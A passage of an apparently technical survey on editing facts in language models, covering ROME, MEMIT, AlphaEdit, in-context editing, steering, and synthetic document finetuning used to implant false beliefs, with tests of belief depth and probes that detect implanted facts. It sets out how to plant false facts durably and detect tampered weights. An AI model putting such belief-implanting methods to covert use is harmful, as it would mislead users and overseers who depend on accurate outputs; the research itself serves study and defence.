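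A tester can choose the layer by trying edits on other facts and comparing the results. Many users don't trace. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at the layer a software library sets by default.

### Scoring the answers a model writes

Most of the near-perfect scores above come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods by using them to correct models' wrong answers. The questions came from a set of 19,249 drawn from three popular benchmarks. They compared the usual scoring with a more realistic one.

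The usual scoring uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model gets "Horacio" as input before it has to predict "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The scorer also stops the model once its output has as many tokens as the correct answer, and gives credit for partial matches. In the realistic test, the model gets an instruction and a question, writes its answer token by token, and decides when to stop. Another language model then grades the whole answer.

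The table shows the percentage of edits to Llama-3-8B that succeeded. WISE and GRACE store edits in modules they add to the model.

| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | After 1,000 successive edits, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

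The paper's main result is an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier work. GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%) lower that average. ROME reached 58.5% on the same model, so the average understates how well the older methods work.

Much of the drop comes from what the model writes after the new answer. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the question and cut off its answers at the correct length, the grader accepted 95.4% of ROME's edits. When the model had to end its own answers, the figure was 47.8%. One edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In such cases the edit put the new answer into the model, but the output is still unusable. A tester should score whether the new answer appears separately from the text that follows it, because a better stopping rule might fix the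 repetition but can't supply a missing fact.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Organisations that correct a model regularly would make edits one after another, and the errors can build up. In the two-dimensional example, one edit shifts the output for $(1, 1)$ by 3, and further edits with similar keys add their own shifts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT on long sequences of edits. The models gradually forgot earlier edits and other facts, then suddenly collapsed. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many edited facts as those edited with MEMIT.

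When Yang and colleagues applied MEMIT edits in five batches, the first batch worked well at first but lost much of its effect as they applied the others. Inserting all 1,000 facts in one batch worked better than inserting them in smaller groups, but no method in their batch tests reached 30% for 1,000 edits under realistic scoring.

AlphaEdit was meant to solve this problem. After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, it scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on generalisation, while MEMIT scored 65.7% and 64.7%. Its locality was 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model, so the projection reduced the damage to neighbouring facts but didn't prevent it. These figures come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, so they don't measure how AlphaEdit would perform in the realistic test.

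Work from 2026 gives several explanations for the collapse and ways to delay it. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits distort the dominant singular directions of a weight matrix, along which the matrix has its largest effects. General abilities depend on these directions, so the paper's method, REVIVE, removes the parts of each update that interfere with them. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies a normalisation step that several successful methods share. This step can let early edits make later ones more stable, and performance collapses immediately without it.

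*HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. It reports that both early and recent edits to Llama-3-8B still work after 20,000 edits from zsRE, while AlphaEdit and other methods often lose early edits or produce broken text. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) observes that batch editing still works at 10,000 edits, while successive editing does much worse. It proposes a way to add edits one at a time that produces exactly the same weights as a single batch.

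Other tests show limits after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measures whether edited models use new facts while following instructions. The paper's own method scored 67.3% overall after 20 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 59.2% after 40. A claim that a method survives 20,000 edits therefore means little unless we know how the model had to use the edited facts. Answering short questions in a familiar format is much easier than following instructions that use a fact in a new way.

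### Detecting and undoing an edit

Someone who has a model's original weights can subtract them from a copy's weights to check whether anyone has edited the copy. A single ROME edit shows up as a rank-one difference in one matrix, and removing that difference restores the original model exactly.

Even without the original weights, an edit can be detected from the form of the update. ROME adds a multiple of the same row vector to every row of the matrix. For example, the update could be $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, where both rows are multiples of $(1, 2)$. A large edit can therefore make the rows of the edited matrix more similar to one another. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer, and uses the changed matrix to identify the relation, such as a landmark's location.

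The same property may allow a tester to undo an edit. If the added direction stands out, the tester can remove it from the matrix, although this also removes whatever the original weights contained along that direction. Removal should be harder with MEMIT, which divides a change among several layers, and with a large batch of edits, whose combined update has a higher rank. This method also doesn't show who made the edit or whether it was malicious or a correction. A developer who expects to revise facts should therefore keep the original weights and a record of every edit.

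## Changing a fact through the prompt, and why this resembles a weight edit

The simplest way to make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome is to put that statement in the prompt. But the added sentence can also change answers that it shouldn't, just as a weight edit can.

### Adding examples to the new fact

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, developed in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which puts worked examples ahead of the new fact. Each example contains some other new fact, a prompt, and the answer the model should give. There are three kinds:

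- **Copy:** the prompt repeats the wording of the new fact, and the answer is the new one.
- **Update:** the prompt rewords the fact, and the answer is still the new one.
- **Retain:** the prompt is about something else, and the answer stays as it was. One such example might state that the Colosseum is in Madrid, then complete "The Trevi Fountain is in" with "Rome".

Zheng and colleagues used 32 examples from CounterFact records that were not in the test. For each edit, they picked the records most similar to the fact they wanted to change and put the most similar ones last, closest to the question. They scored the results in percent, with the same measures as for weight edits. The last column of the table shows the average probability of the original answer on prompts about neighbouring subjects, minus that of the new answer, in percentage points.

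| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Lead of the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-J, new fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | −2.8 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100.0 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100.0 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| OPT-175B, new fact alone | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | −7.8 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100.0 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 45.5 |

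Stating the new fact alone nearly always works, but it also changes many answers about other subjects. With "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in the prompt, a model would prefer Rome to Paris for most other Paris landmarks too. The examples in IKE prevent most of these unwanted changes. In the REMEDI comparison, a stated fact got a perfect neighbourhood score, which suggests that the prompts about other subjects did not contain the new fact.

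Zheng and colleagues report that IKE beats ROME by 30 points on specificity, but that gap is in the last column, which measures how much more probable the original answer is than the new one for neighbouring facts. ROME is slightly ahead on the share of neighbouring answers that stay correct. The original answer's lead is 35.2 points with IKE and 7.4 in the unedited model, so IKE made the original answers more likely rather than preserving the model's predictions about neighbours. This is probably because the examples in the prompt show what sort of answer to give and sometimes contain the original answer.

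### When the model falls back on its stored answer

A model follows a fact stated in the prompt most reliably when the question repeats the fact's wording. When the prompt contained only the new fact, GPT-J gave the new answer an average lead of 80.9 points over the old one on the original wording, but only 32.9 points on a paraphrase. IKE raised these leads to 91.7 and 64.5 points. Some of the success on the original wording may therefore come from copying the prompt.

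The choice of examples also matters. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one IKE edit that worked on the original question but failed on a paraphrase, and another that failed on both. The retain examples for the second edit mixed facts about languages with facts about places, and using only examples about places fixed it.

More retain examples protect neighbouring facts but can make the edit itself fail. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to build the prompt one example at a time and to decide when to stop. An earlier method of this kind earned reward only for successful edits, so it learned to leave out the retain examples. Wang and colleagues subtract penalties for the other two kinds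 of failure:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{edit works}] - \lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{paraphrase fails}] - \lambda_2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{neighbour changes}]$$

On Llama-3.2-3B, this raised edit success from 87.1% to 91.1% and the share of neighbouring answers that stayed the same from 41.0% to 63.4%. Success on paraphrases fell slightly, from 79.1% to 77.7%. So even with a prompt built for the purpose, the model failed to give the new answer to about one paraphrased question in five, and more than a third of the neighbouring answers changed.

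Other tests show the same weakness. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), IKE scored over 99% on Llama-2-7B for both the original questions and paraphrases. But it scored 64.1% on unrelated facts and 70.8% on portability, which measures whether the model can use the new fact to answer related questions.

The model's existing knowledge probably also affects whether a prompt can change its answer. In the earlier experiment with misleading context, answers seemed more stable when the model had related knowledge, so a prompt that places the Eiffel Tower in another city may work less often than one that does the same for an obscure chapel. The models in these editing tests date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones may follow a stated fact more reliably.

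IKE's long prompts also limit how many edits it can handle, as *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) points out. That paper's method picks out the edits relevant to each question and adjusts the model's output during generation. It loses little accuracy with up to 5,000 edits. Such a system fails if it picks the wrong edit, as SERAC does when its classifier is wrong.

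### Writing a prompt as a weight change

A prompt doesn't change any weights, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) proved that, for any one token, the prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a rank-one change to the MLP's first weight matrix.

Take the final "of" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and suppose that someone adds "The Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome" at the start. Attention brings information from the added sentence into the vector at "of". The MLP processes only that vector, so the sentence can affect the MLP only by changing its input. Let

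- $a$ be the MLP's input at this token without the added sentence,
- $a_{\text{ctx}}$ be its input at the same token with the sentence, and
- $W_1$ be the MLP's first weight matrix.

The MLP begins by multiplying its input by $W_1$. To get the effect of the sentence without including it, we need a change $\Delta W_1$ that gives the same product from the old input:

$$(W_1 + \Delta W_1)\,a = W_1 a_{\text{ctx}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W_1\,a = W_1(a_{\text{ctx}} - a)$$

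Many matrices satisfy this. The equation fixes only the inner product of each row of $\Delta W_1$ with $a$, and the shortest row with a given inner product is a multiple of $a$. Using the shortest row every time gives the smallest possible change:

$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{W_1(a_{\text{ctx}} - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

We can check this by multiplying both sides by $a$. Since $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, the denominator cancels and leaves $W_1(a_{\text{ctx}} - a)$. The later steps of the MLP then receive the same numbers as they would with the sentence in the prompt, so they produce the same output. The change has rank one and doesn't affect inputs orthogonal to $a$. It requires only that $a$ isn't zero.

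In a real transformer, the output of attention also bypasses the MLP and goes straight into the hidden state. The full theorem therefore adds a second correction, a vector that makes up for this part of the change. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to a steering vector.

### The same form as ROME

With $C$ set to the identity matrix, ROME's update to the MLP's second matrix, $W_2$, is

$$\Delta W_2 = \frac{(v_* - W_2 k_*)\,k_*^\top}{\lVert k_*\rVert^2}$$

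In both formulas, we subtract the current output from the output we want, multiply the difference by the input as a row vector, and divide by the input's squared length.

| | Prompt | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | First MLP matrix, $W_1$ | Second MLP matrix, $W_2$ |
| Input | $a$, the input at one token without the added text | $k_*$, the average key at "Tower" |
| Output we want | $W_1 a_{\text{ctx}}$, which follows from attention | $v_*$, which the tester finds by gradient descent |
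| Where it applies | One token in one run | Every run of the edited model |

Dherin and colleagues suggest that ROME and similar methods act on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its prompt. The match between the formulas is weak evidence for this. Both formulas give the smallest change to a matrix that makes it map one given input to one chosen output, and the solution to that problem always has this form. The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that can't answer factual questions, and the model never computes $\Delta W_1$ when it processes a prompt.

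Their experiments offer some evidence beyond the algebra. They took a transformer trained on linear regression, gave it a series of worked examples and calculated the weight changes those examples implied. They also trained its MLP weights on the same examples by gradient descent. The two kinds of weight change reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. However, linear regression is far simpler than recalling where a tower stands, and the experiment didn't involve language.

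### Why the implied change is not a stored fact

The formula gives a different matrix for each token. Suppose that $W_1$ is the identity matrix, and that the added sentence changes the MLP's input at one token from $(1, 2)$ to $(6, 2)$. The formula then gives the same matrix as the earlier two-dimensional ROME example:

$$\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

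At another token, the sentence changes the input from $(2, -1)$ to $(2, 4)$. The first matrix maps $(2, -1)$ to zero, so it can't reproduce this change. The formula gives $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$ instead. Here the two tokens' original inputs are at right angles, so the sum of the matrices, $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$, works for both. But it also shifts an input of $(1, 1)$ by $(3, 1)$, regardless of how the sentence would have changed that input. In two dimensions, a matrix that matches the sentence at these two tokens can't be adjusted to match a third. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but people can ask about the tower in far more ways than that.

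The implied change also disappears as soon as someone deletes the sentence about Rome.

### Extending the theorem to current models

The first proof covered simplified blocks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to any token and any block, and included layer normalisation, which rescales the MLP's input. The general formula is the one above, with $a$ and $a_{\text{ctx}}$ as the MLP's full input after layer normalisation. Innocenti and Achour tested it on a five-layer transformer that solved regression problems.

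Models such as Google's Gemma needed a further extension, first released in November 2025. The original proof puts the second correction into a bias, a constant vector that the MLP adds at the end, and Gemma's MLPs have none. They also have two input matrices instead of one. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, apply the rank-one formula to both input matrices, then change the factors $m$ that rescale the MLP's output:

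$$\Delta m = (h_{\text{ctx}} - h) \oslash u$$

Here $h$ and $h_{\text{ctx}}$ are the hidden states after attention without and with the context, $u$ is the MLP's output before rescaling, and $\oslash$ divides vectors entry by entry. Every entry of $u$ must be nonzero, and very small entries cause rounding errors, so Goldwaser and colleagues also developed a more stable version.

Goldwaser and colleagues alter a whole model one block at a time. Once the first block produces the same output as it would with the prompt, the second block receives the right input and can be altered in the same way. They tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, using a prompt requesting a Mars weather forecast written by an annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the altered models gave nearly the same scores to possible next tokens as the original models did with it. But they recalculated the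 weights for every new token, and each calculation included the text already written.

They also note that, in theory, changing the last block alone could reproduce the effect of a whole prompt, although this caused problems in practice. An edit that produces the same output as a prompt therefore doesn't show which layers the prompt acted on. Hase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about successful ROME edits.

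### Turning a prompt into one fixed change

To keep the effect of a prompt after deleting it, one needs a single matrix that works for many tokens. Dherin and colleagues calculate the exact change for each of $K$ sample inputs and look for the matrix $\Delta$ that best reproduces them all:

$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert \Delta a_j - \Delta W_{1,j}\,a_j\rVert^2$$

In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, a matrix fitted to only a few inputs worked poorly on new ones, but with up to 100 inputs, its results came close to those of the full prompt.

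Skianis and Likas (2026) ran a harder test in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They tried to make Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, do six tasks, including naming capitals and translating words into French, without examples in the prompt. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model scored 89.3% on average. With a fixed rank-one weight change based on the formula of Dherin and colleagues instead, it averaged 12.8%, scoring 58.8% on capitals but 0% on translation and arithmetic.

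A rank-one change can do much better. When Skianis and Likas trained one by gradient descent on the same 16 examples, it scored 88.2%. The formula finds the smallest change that works for one token, which often works poorly for others. They adjusted only the layer and the size of the formula's change, so a better version of it may exist. They also didn't test two other recent methods for writing a prompt into the weights.

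In the main experiment, four leading AI models edited Qwen's weights directly, without computing gradients. In the runs that finished, average accuracy ranged from 88.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 93.0% for Gemini 4 Argon. In most runs, the models measured how the examples shifted Qwen's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the weights, often in a few MLP units that responded to the prompt's format.

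The edits depended on the format of the prompts. When the researchers reworded the prompts as questions and answers, the models edited by Fable 5.1 scored 13%, while examples in the prompt still gave 89%. In another set of runs, the editors were told that their edits would have to work for four wordings. Average accuracy over those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

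Part of the editors' success came from their own knowledge of the tasks, because they added correct examples beyond the 16 they were given. When they could use only those 16, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%. The tests also provide little evidence about false facts. Qwen had already learned most of the capitals, so the edit only had to make it name them. To answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it would have to contradict its training.

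### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

The matrix formulas apply to one token at a time and don't predict how many examples it takes to change a model's answer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, make that prediction by treating the model as though it weighs two hypotheses, such as "I should answer as a narcissist" and "I should answer as usual". In Bayesian terms, examples in the prompt are evidence for the first hypothesis. Steering changes its prior, meaning how likely the model treats it as being before any evidence. The log-odds are

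$$\log\frac{p(\text{new behaviour})}{p(\text{usual behaviour})} = b + s\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting value, $m$ is the strength of steering, $s$ is the effect of each unit of strength, and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and a positive $\alpha$ means that each new example adds less than the one before.

The formula predicts that the probability of the new behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and that steering moves the curve left or right. It also gives the number of examples at which the new behaviour becomes more likely than the usual one:

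$$N^* = \left(-\frac{s\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b = -4$, $s = \gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch takes 16 examples without steering and 4 with a steering strength of 2. Near the switching point, a little steering can therefore change a model's behaviour abruptly.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. For each, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit the persona, and steered it along the difference of means. They fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

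This is good evidence that the two effects add in log-odds, at least for these personas. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, because the formula adds $s\,m$ to the evidence from the examples and would fit equally well if steering supplied a fixed amount of evidence and left the prior alone. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, not single answers. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, stopped following the formula at high strengths, and had no clear effect in some models.

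The experiments didn't include facts about the world, but the account predicts that adding a vector pointing from Paris to Rome should reduce the number of IKE-style examples the model needs before it answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The margin between the two answers is already in log-odds, so we could check whether the effects of the vector and the examples are additive.

### Comparing methods neuron by neuron

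*Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing methods by the MLP neurons they affect. A neuron here is one entry in the vector that ROME calls a key, which lies between the MLP's two matrices. The paper studies four methods. Two change the MLP, by scaling selected neurons or by fine-tuning its second matrix. The other two change hidden states, by steering or by adjusting a feature in a sparse autoencoder.

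To compare them, the researchers had to express every edit in terms of neurons. For a change $\Delta h$ to a hidden state, they calculated which neuron values would have produced it and divided by the current values $n$:

$$\Delta n = (W_2^{+}\,\Delta h) \oslash n$$

$W_2^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of the MLP's second matrix. For fine-tuning, neurons were ranked by how much the matching columns of $W_2$ had changed.

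The paper applies all four methods to add emotions such as anger to the output of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Its abstract claims that neurons overlap strongly within each pair of methods, but the results support this for only one pair. In layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the two methods that change hidden states shared 66.4% of their top neurons. The other pair, neuron scaling and fine-tuning, shared 6.1%, still more than the 0.4% to 2.7% shared by methods from different pairs.

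Even the 66.4% overlap may be partly a product of the calculation. Dividing by $n$ makes any neuron with a value near zero look strongly affected, whatever the edit. Running the same calculation on a random vector would show how much of the overlap this explains. The study also leaves out edits to facts, on the grounds that ROME and MEMIT are unsuited to broad concepts such as anger. The proposal gives a common unit for comparing edits, but it doesn't yet show that they work in the same way.

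### Which differences matter

The most obvious differences between these ways of changing a fact are practical.

| Method | What it affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context edit | Questions asked with the new fact in the prompt | While the text stays in the prompt | Delete the text |
| Activation edit | The runs, layers and tokens where someone applies it | One run at a time | Stop applying it |
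| Weight edit | Everyone who runs the edited model | Until someone changes the weights again | Restore the original weights or subtract the recorded change |

Of the three methods, only an in-context edit works without access to the model's internals, but the model has to process the added text every time. It is the best choice for a temporary change or a test.

For a single token, changing the input to the MLP, adding a vector to its output and changing its weights can all produce the same hidden state. *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, goes further and describes both fine-tuning and steering as weight changes that a control signal switches on.

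Steering vectors, ROME edits and prompts differ mathematically in how their effects depend on the input. A steering vector adds the same amount to every hidden state it is applied to. ROME's update adds an amount proportional to how closely the current key matches one direction. A prompt's effect depends on attention, which weighs the added text differently for each token. In simplified attention without the softmax, that effect is a fixed matrix times a vector for the current token, but with ordinary attention it generally can't be written this way.

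A prompt can therefore make finer distinctions than a single vector or a rank-one edit, such as changing the answer for the Eiffel Tower but not for the Louvre. Whether it does so depends on the model and the examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the new fact, GPT-J changed far more answers about neighbouring subjects than it did after a ROME edit.

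## Checking whether a changed fact is held

Most of the scores for edits so far come from asking a model about the changed fact directly. A model could pass such a test by completing one kind of sentence with "Rome" and still give a visitor directions to Paris. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a stricter standard, which they call belief depth. It measures how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, and they test it in three parts:

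- **Use in indirect tasks.** The model applies the fact when a task depends on it but doesn't mention it. If someone asks how long it takes to drive from Naples to the Eiffel Tower, the answer should be a few hours, not most of a day.
- **Persistence under challenge.** The model keeps to the fact when someone tells it to look for mistakes, argues against it or makes it reason for longer.
- **Likeness to true statements.** The hidden states for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" resemble those for statements the model treats as true.

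The tester should also run every test on the unedited model. Otherwise, a false answer that the model already gave before the edit will look like a result of the edit.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Slocum and colleagues compared prompting and AlphaEdit with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of generated documents written as though the new fact were true. They adapted SDF from a method that Rowan Wang and colleagues published earlier in 2025. SDF has four steps.

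1. **Describe the changed world.** The tester writes several paragraphs in which the fact is true, with background and consequences. For the Eiffel Tower, these could say why Eiffel built it in Rome and which river it overlooks. This settles questions that a fact triple leaves open.
2. **Generate documents.** A language model lists document types, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them. It then criticises and revises each one.
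3. **Add a tag and ordinary text.** The tester puts a short tag at the start of every generated document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. **Train the model.** Training continues on the whole collection, with the usual task of predicting the next token.

For a generated document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ after the tag $g$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid g, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

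The model reads the tag but is not trained to predict it, so it learns to write about the fact after the tag and is less likely to bring the fact up elsewhere.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or about 20 million tokens in total. Generating them with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80. For the less extreme facts, 10,000 documents were enough to make the model answer direct questions as if the false version were true.

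The variety of the documents matters most for indirect tasks. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them, down to a single instruction that only asked for paraphrases of the description. This made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it.

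The realism of the documents matters much less. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible facts, even though the model could identify the documents as false when asked. Training failed for all the facts only when they used chats instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true.

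They trained the model through adapters, which are low-rank matrices added to its weights. The main experiments used rank 64, but rank 1 also worked well when training made ten passes through the documents instead of one. A low-rank weight change is therefore not necessarily shallow.

### Twenty-four false facts

In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts into four classes by how strongly each conflicts with the model's prior knowledge.

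| Class | Example of a false fact | Conflict with training |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
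| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome would belong in the last class.

For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence claims and turned every claim into an edit that replaces one object with another. The next table summarises the three methods' results.

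| Test | Prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks | Usually uses the false fact | Mostly fails | Usually uses the false fact |
| Instruction to doubt what it was taught | Belief drops substantially | Fails | Belief drops slightly |
| Debate with another model | Often gives way | Fails | Holds for most facts |
| Standard truth probe | Reads most facts as true | Poor | Reads most facts as true |
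| Probe trained to find implanted facts | Finds them | Finds them | Misses only the most plausible |

The egregious facts were the main exception to SDF's success. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question predicted much of the variation in success, with an $r^2$ of about 0.6 on most tests. A tester can therefore estimate beforehand how hard a fact will be to implant.

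### Using the fact without being told to

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model held this belief, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

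A further example shows why the judge has to read the reasoning as well as the answer: a model that uses the false fact can give almost the same answer as one that doesn't. The false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The models had to estimate the tuition revenue of degree programmes combining psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the false fact as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it, but estimated $23 million. The AlphaEdit model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million.

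The judge could also label a response ambiguous, and the researchers excluded those responses from the score. This can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a model gives ten answers about the Eiffel Tower. Four imply it is in Rome, one implies it is in Paris, and five are ambiguous. The method scores 80%, although the model used the new fact in only 40% of its answers.

The scores for events after the cutoff need particular care. The unedited model often favoured the false version too, because the real events were surprising and the false version was usually that they hadn't happened. The unedited model also declined to answer 50% of the open-ended questions about these events, while the SDF model declined 20%. The scores exclude these refusals.

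AlphaEdit's failure is partly due to the kind of fact tested. Many claims had long subjects, such as "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment", so the key that AlphaEdit takes from the subject's last token also contained information about the rest of the phrase. Shorter subjects lost the context that connected the claims to each other. A simple fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, would suit AlphaEdit better. But generating many more edits for each claim did not consistently help, and the earlier results on ripple effects show similar failures with simple triples.

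### Persistence under challenge

Slocum and colleagues first asked the model open-ended questions about each false fact, then put pressure on its answers in several ways. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns.

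In one case, the false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. After the warning about finetuning, the SDF model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models said that it had failed. In the debate, the SDF model defended the false result with details about rural turnout. The prompted model ended by conceding that its story was "problematic", but didn't clearly return to the true result.

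SDF was less reliable for egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model on only one of these tasks would therefore give the wrong impression of how firmly it holds the fact.

More reasoning made little difference. The researchers repeated the open-ended questions with six false facts and Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They encouraged it to look for contradictions and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false and true versions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The low rate may be due more to how developers train models to reason than to the implanted facts, because such training rarely rewards a model for questioning what it has learned.

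One challenge did weaken the SDF facts considerably. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, the models often accepted it. In the control, the search returned the false version to the unedited model, which accepted it about as often for most classes of fact, even though it had learned the true one. So when a model accepts authoritative text that contradicts an implanted fact, that is only weak evidence that the fact is shallow.

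Slocum and colleagues also tested whether an SDF model might only be pretending to believe the false facts. They told the unedited model to pretend that each false fact was true, and it scored well on direct questions. Its score fell when they asked it to examine its own reasoning, and again when the false answer would have caused real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the SDF model gave the false answer in these harmful cases much more often than the pretending model. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, but it also shows a danger of implanting false facts.

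### When the probe and the debate disagree

For the third part of the check, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on the edited model's hidden states for 200 statements that put real people, companies or plants into the right or wrong category. They then tested the probe on pairs of answers to questions about each implanted fact. A pair counted as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

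By this measure, prompting worked about as well as SDF for most facts, but the prompted models often abandoned the same facts in debate. The probe reads the hidden states of a single run, in which the prompt contains persuasive text. The true fact remains in the weights, and a later challenge can bring it out. When the researchers added the warning about finetuning to the prompt, the probe's score for implanted belief fell more for prompted models than for SDF models.

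The probe may also have tracked the expected answer instead of the truth, as some of Jayabahu's ally-only probes did. A system prompt that emphatically states a false claim makes the false answer the expected one, so such a probe would classify it as true.

The probe's accuracy also depended on the format of the questions. When the researchers wrote the answers as full sentences in a chat, the probe classified many false answers as true even in the unedited model, so its results in that format provide little evidence about any of the methods.

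Many of the facts implanted with SDF survived debate and passed the standard probe, but another probe could still distinguish them from true facts.

### A probe trained to find implanted facts

A standard probe learns one difference between true and false statements from facts nobody has edited. It could classify an implanted falsehood as true even if the falsehood differs from true statements in some other way. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained what they call adversarial probes to find any single direction that separates the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

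They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together. They added 20 facts that they had not implanted, which made 60 topics, each with true and false statements. The test then used a leave-one-out design:

1. Set aside all the statements about one topic.
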